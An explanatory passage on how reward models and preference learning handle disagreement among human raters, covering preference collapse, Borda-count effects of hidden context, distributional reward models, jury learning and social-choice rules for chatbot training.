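With β = 0.1 and a reference model that is equally likely to give either response, the odds in favour of Response 2 are exp(0.41/0.1), or 1.5¹⁰, which is about 58 to 1. Response 2 therefore makes up 98% of the assistant's answers, although only 60% of the labels favoured it. The table shows how often the assistant gives the majority's response for other splits and penalties.

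| Split in the labels | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51/49 | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 60/40 | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 80/20 | 80% | 94% | over 99.99% |

With no penalty, the assistant would always give the higher-scoring response, even if annotators split 51/49. Xiao and colleagues call the near-total loss of a minority preference "preference collapse".

The reference model can also distort the result, because it rarely gives two responses equal probability. When Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of responses from a version of Llama 2, the model often gave one response nearly all of the pair's combined probability, possibly because the responses differed in length. If the reference model favoured Response 1 by 99 to 1, the trained assistant would give Response 1 about 63% of the time, although only 40% of users prefer it.

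Majority voting before training makes the collapse worse. Suppose the developer asks five users about each pair and keeps only the majority's choice. For a single pair, fitting the label "Response 2" perfectly would require an infinite gap between the scores. Over many similar pairs, some panels will favour the other response, but about 68% will choose the one most users prefer. That raises the gap from 0.41 to 0.77, and with β = 0.1 the odds rise from 58:1 to about 2,100:1.

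Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the usual penalty with a term that rewards variety, so that the ideal assistant reproduces the 60/40 split. In tests on two small models, a measure of the mismatch between the assistant and the reward model fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for one and from 1.16 to 0.68 for the other.

An assistant that reproduces the split can satisfy fewer users than one that always gives the majority's choice. If 60% of users prefer Response 2, always giving it would satisfy 60% of them, while choosing at random in those proportions would give 52% the response they prefer (0.6² + 0.4²). Variety is more useful when someone asks for several poems and can pick one.

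### Hidden context and the Borda count

The response that wins by 58 to 1 is less useful on average (3.2 against 3.4 on the earlier 1-to-5 scale), because the students lose more from it than the others gain.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) explains this with hidden context, which is anything that affects a label but isn't in the reward model's input. Here the hidden context is the kind of user, but it could also be the rater's mood or which of two guidelines she was following. In the paper's example, a college-admissions chatbot learns to leave out any mention of a grant for low-income students because most of its users are well off and would rather read something else.

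Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when preferences depend on hidden context, standard preference learning ranks responses by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory. A response's Borda count is the average probability that a rater prefers it to another response. They assume unlimited data, a reward model flexible enough to give any response any score, and comparisons between randomly chosen responses.

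With only two responses, the Borda count simply follows the majority. A third response can change the result. Suppose the model sometimes writes Response 3, a page of equations:

| | Children (40%) | Students (40%) | Novelists (20%) | Average usefulness | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 3.4 | 0.70 |
| Response 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 3.2 | 0.60 |
| Response 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2.2 | 0.20 |

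Response 2 still beats each of the others by 60% to 40%. But everyone prefers Response 1 to Response 3, so Response 1's count is 0.7, the average of 0.4 and 1, which is the highest of the three. If the developer samples all three equally often, Response 1's fitted score is about 0.3 higher than Response 2's. With β = 0.1 and a reference model that gives the two responses equal probability, the assistant is then about 21 times as likely to give Response 1 as Response 2, even though nobody's opinion of the two has changed.

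The new ranking matches average usefulness only by luck. If Response 3 made up less than a fifth of the sampled responses, Response 2 would come first again. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) show in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that this dependence on sampling persists with more data and also affects direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains the assistant on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

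Raters can exploit the Borda count too. If the children and novelists falsely said they preferred the equations to Response 1, Response 1's count would fall from 0.70 to 0.40 and their favourite would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters therefore have an incentive to misreport their preferences, although a hired rater would need to know a lot about the other labels to do it well.

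The Borda count can also favour a compromise that few people want. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, one type of user strongly prefers long summaries, an equally common type strongly prefers short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium ones. Medium summaries get the highest Borda count even though long and short ones have a higher average benefit.

Medium summaries win this example narrowly, with a count of 0.503 against 0.498. With β = 0.1 and a reference model that gives each option equal probability, the assistant would still write medium summaries 36% of the time, compared with about 2% if the scores reflected average benefit.

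Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover average benefit from comparisons alone. If the students had scored Response 1 at 3 instead of 5, they would still have preferred it to Response 2, so every label on that pair would have been the same. But Response 1's average would have been 2.6, below Response 2's 3.2.

Hidden context does less damage when it adds the same kind of random variation to every response, because the Borda count and average benefit then give the same ranking. Slips of attention may come close to meeting this condition, but differences between users usually don't, because they affect some responses much more than others.

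Shirali and colleagues found that if each comparison comes with a second one from the same rater, a developer can estimate how much raters vary and partly correct for it. If every type of user labels every pair, training a policy directly on the labels can find the best policy for the average user, but only by discarding the pairs on which the types disagree. The researchers prove that no direct method can use those pairs and still be guaranteed to find that policy. A developer who wants to use them has to train separate reward models, which takes more computation.

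### How reward models and model judges treat divided pairs

These proofs assume perfect training. Zhang and colleagues tested how real reward models treat pairs on which preferences diverge. They trained models based on Llama 3 8B on MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and evaluated them on 500 new pairs from each dataset.

One model, trained on merged HelpSteer2 labels, predicted a helpfulness score for each response in a pair. The two scores were almost as far apart when raters disagreed as when they agreed on a winner. The average gap was 1.57 points when raters agreed on a winner, 1.22 when their preferences diverged, and 1.34 when each response had at least one rater who significantly preferred it. When raters agreed on a tie, the gap fell to 0.86.

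On MultiPref, training the Bradley-Terry model on every label, instead of merging each pair's labels into one, made it less confident overall but no better at predicting which pairs would divide people. Its average confidence in the response it scored higher fell from 79% to 67% where raters agreed on a winner, and from 66% to 58% where they agreed on a tie.

Zhang and colleagues measured that ability with AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen diverging pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen non-diverging pair. The ordinary reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49, slightly below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

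A single score per story can't show whether raters are indifferent or divided. The right gap between two stories' scores is zero if everyone thinks the stories are equally good, and also if half the raters love the first and half love the second.

A distributional reward model can distinguish pairs of responses that raters find about equally good from pairs that raters disagree about, because it predicts a range of scores for each response. In Zhang and colleagues' version, raters call a tie when the two scores differ by less than 0.5 and have a strong preference when they differ by at least 1.5. Suppose the average difference is zero for each of two pairs of stories. If the differences for the first pair have a standard deviation of 0.3, about 90% of raters will call a tie. If the standard deviation for the second pair is 2, only 20% will call a tie and 45% will have a strong preference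 one way or the other.

The best distributional models detected diverging pairs with an AUROC of 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.648 on HelpSteer2, about 0.16 higher than the comparable Bradley-Terry models. They are still weak detectors, since they would rank a diverging pair below an agreed one more than a third of the time. The best detector predicted individual raters' preferences as accurately as the ordinary models on MultiPref, but was about two percentage points less accurate than the best ordinary model on HelpSteer2.

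Zhang and colleagues also tested a model judge that could call a tie. On MultiPref, it picked a winner about as often when raters diverged (73.8% of pairs) as when they agreed (73.1%). On HelpSteer2, it picked a winner somewhat less often when raters diverged (57.3%) than when they agreed (64.6%).

The judge also favoured particular kinds of response. When raters were divided over whether a chatbot should comply or refuse, it chose the compliant response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. Between two refusals, it usually preferred one that suggested a solution and marked down one that plainly said the chatbot couldn't help. In a separate test on underspecified requests, responses that covered several readings averaged 8.48 out of 10, compared with 6.94 for responses that asked for clarification.

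The researchers then used a distributional model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a chatbot benchmark made of real user requests. In 21 of them, some chatbots complied and others refused, and WildBench's judge preferred the compliant response every time. In six others, one chatbot asked for clarification, and that response lost five times.

Six cases are few, and a clarifying question may lose because it was unnecessary. The 21 refusals are stronger evidence of a consistent bias, though the judge could have been right about some of them. Either way, a developer who wants the chatbot to refuse when raters disagree about safety will get a lower score for following that policy. Zhang and colleagues recommend removing divisive prompts from general tests of ability. That would make the scores fairer, but the developer would need another test for how the chatbot handles those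 prompts.

### Distributions, juries and personal rewards

After a distributional model flags a response as divisive, the developer still has to decide how to handle it. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried a cautious approach, using Anthropic data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They withheld from the model which question each rater had answered.

Their model detected the mixture of labels, since the responses themselves accounted for only 0.53 of the variation in scores for the combined labels, compared with 0.89 for the helpfulness labels alone and 0.77 for the harmlessness labels alone. They then ranked each response by the bottom 1% of its predicted scores instead of its average. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined labels preferred a harmful response to a safe one on 25.1% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. With the new ranking, one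 distributional model did so on 13.4%, and its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

Caution is sensible when a low score means a response is dangerous, but it works badly for matters of taste, because a poem that a few readers hate would lose to one that nobody minds. The method also did worse on disagreements between people. When Zhang and colleagues trained this kind of model on individual raters' labels, it predicted the raters' preferences only 53% of the time on MultiPref and 57% on HelpSteer2. Their own version, which also learned from ties and from the strength of each preference, reached 66% and 68%.

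A related approach trains a model on soft labels, such as "60% Response 2", instead of a single winner. *Perspectives in Play* (Muscato, Passaro and colleagues, 2025) compared soft labels with majority votes on hate speech, abusive language, irony and stance towards controversial topics. The models trained on soft labels matched the spread of human answers more closely in all four tasks. Some improvement is unsurprising, since the test measured what those models were trained to predict. They were also usually better at predicting the majority's answer, but less confident about irony and stance.

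A soft label doesn't record which raters disagreed. Other methods represent each rater separately, often as a list of numbers that a model learns from that rater's labels. Xu and Jurgens say this approach works best when thousands of raters have each labelled only a few items, because the model can apply what it learns about one rater to similar raters.

In jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, a model predicts how individual raters would vote, and the developer chooses which kinds of people sit on the jury. In the Schrödinger's cat example, a jury of four children, four students and two novelists would choose Response 2 by six votes to four. If the developer replaced two of the children with students, Response 1 would win by the same margin.

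Using a jury of predicted raters makes the choice of judges explicit, while under a majority vote that choice is implicit in which raters were hired. The developer still has to justify who is on the jury. Xu and Jurgens found that most work on fairness in this field measures how results differ between groups without saying which differences are acceptable. The predicted jurors may also vote differently from real members of their groups.

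Personalised rewards score responses for one user at a time, which avoids the need to choose a jury. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* that averaging over different people gives inaccurate rewards for subgroups. Their method infers a hidden description of each user from her earlier choices and adjusts the reward to fit it. The student could then get Response 1 and the child Response 2.

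The quality of those earlier choices limits how well the method can work. If a user often reverses her own labels, they are an unreliable record of her preferences, and a new user has no labels for the model to learn from. Shirali and colleagues add that a single policy may be preferable where a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual preference.

### Predicting how raters will divide

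Most of these methods would cost less if a model could predict disagreement, because developers would not have to pay several people to label every pair. The Learning with Disagreements shared task is a competition to build such systems. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on its third edition, in which 15 teams submitted predictions for datasets on sarcasm, irony, paraphrase and natural language inference. Teams could predict the overall spread of labels, each rater's label, or both.

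The top-ranked system overall used a language model whose prompt included as many of the rater's past labels as would fit. Those labels produced large gains, while demographic details made almost no difference. Demographic details, especially nationality and ethnicity, did help one team that used a smaller model. The three best systems all predicted individual labels first and then calculated the spread of labels from those predictions, so a developer who wants only the spread may still benefit from knowing who gave each label.

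Predicting individuals' labels was much harder in some datasets than in others. For irony, with 506 raters, the best system got 28.9% of labels wrong, hardly better than the 31.6% error rate from always guessing the most common label. For natural language inference, the best system cut the error rate from 34.5% to 12.4%. But that dataset had only four annotators, and the leading teams also used the annotators' written explanations. An explanation can be nearly enough to identify the label, and a chatbot won't have one from a user who has only typed a request.

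None of the four datasets contained preferences between chatbot responses. Every rater in the test set also appeared in the training data, so the results don't show how well these systems would predict a new rater's labels.

Ni, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, studied chatbot preferences from HelpSteer2 as well as hate speech and emotion labels. They gave models the original guideline and asked what percentage of raters would choose each label. They compared ordinary chat models, both with and without step-by-step reasoning, to DeepSeek-R1 models, which are trained to reason on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code.

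On items that strongly divided raters, the R1 models predicted more accurately than the ordinary models in only 18% of 50 matched comparisons. Asking the ordinary models to reason step by step improved their predictions in 70% of comparisons, so reasoning itself doesn't seem to be the cause. In a sample of 40 hate speech and emotion items, R1 usually focused on the guideline as if everyone would apply it the same way, while the ordinary model took raters' different backgrounds into account. A developer who used R1 to look for persisting disagreement could therefore miss it.

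However, none of the models did well on divided pairs. For HelpSteer2, the average error without examples in the prompt was 27 percentage points for the ordinary models, 20 when they reasoned step by step, and 24 for R1. Ni and colleagues selected items on which the minority made up between a third and half of the raters, so a program that always answered "50%" would have been off by at most 17 points.

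This also makes one of the best results less impressive, that of a small model trained on human labels that was off by only 9 points on the divided HelpSteer2 pairs. The model had probably learned to guess near the middle, because on a random sample its predictions of which pairs would divide raters had a correlation of 0.003 with the actual disagreement. The best large model had a correlation of 0.23. R1 dates from early 2025, and newer reasoning models may do better.

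### When the chatbot can give only one answer

Sometimes the chatbot can give both answers. It could tell the story of the cat in the box and then add a paragraph on quantum measurement for anyone who wants it. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a reasonable way to handle unclear requests. But it makes the response longer, and length is itself a common cause of disagreement. It also can't help when two answers are incompatible.

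Another approach is to rule out responses that are worse for everyone. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) treats each group's preferences as a separate goal and looks for policies that can't be improved for one group without making another worse off. In the Schrödinger's cat example, this eliminates the page of equations, because all three groups prefer Response 1 to it, but gives no basis for choosing between Responses 1 and 2.

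Other rules do choose, but they disagree:

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Most users prefer it to each alternative | Response 2 |
| Highest Borda count, if all three are equally common | Response 1 |
| Highest average usefulness | Response 1 |
| Best score for the group it serves worst | Responses 1 and 2 tie |

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that every method of learning from preferences contains a rule of this kind, whether or not the developer chose it.

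Shirali and colleagues defend the average. Labels show how a person ranks responses and, with some assumptions, how far apart she places them, but they don't show where her scores start. If the developer added 3 to every score the students gave, no label would change. The average would also give the same ranking, because both responses would rise by the same amount. But the rule that protects the worst-served group would switch from a tie to Response 2, since the lowest scores would now be 2 for Response 1 and 4 for Response 2. Shirali and colleagues conclude that only an average, weighted or not, gives a ranking that doesn't depend on arbitrary starting points.

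The argument is good, but it needs a common scale for comparing how much different people care. The Bradley-Terry model estimates how much a person cares from how consistently they make the same choice. But a student might choose Response 1 every time and hardly mind getting the other, while a child who wavers might be badly confused by the wrong one. A developer could ask people to rate how much a response helped them, but would still have to assume that one person's 4 means the same as another's.

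A developer who averages benefit also has to decide whom to include. When the mother asks how to read her daughter's messages in secret, a distributional model might predict that raters will be divided, and a personalised one might learn that Marta wants the chatbot to help. Averaging benefit over users leaves the daughter out, because she isn't one. The developer could include her, but the labels don't show how much weight her privacy should have.
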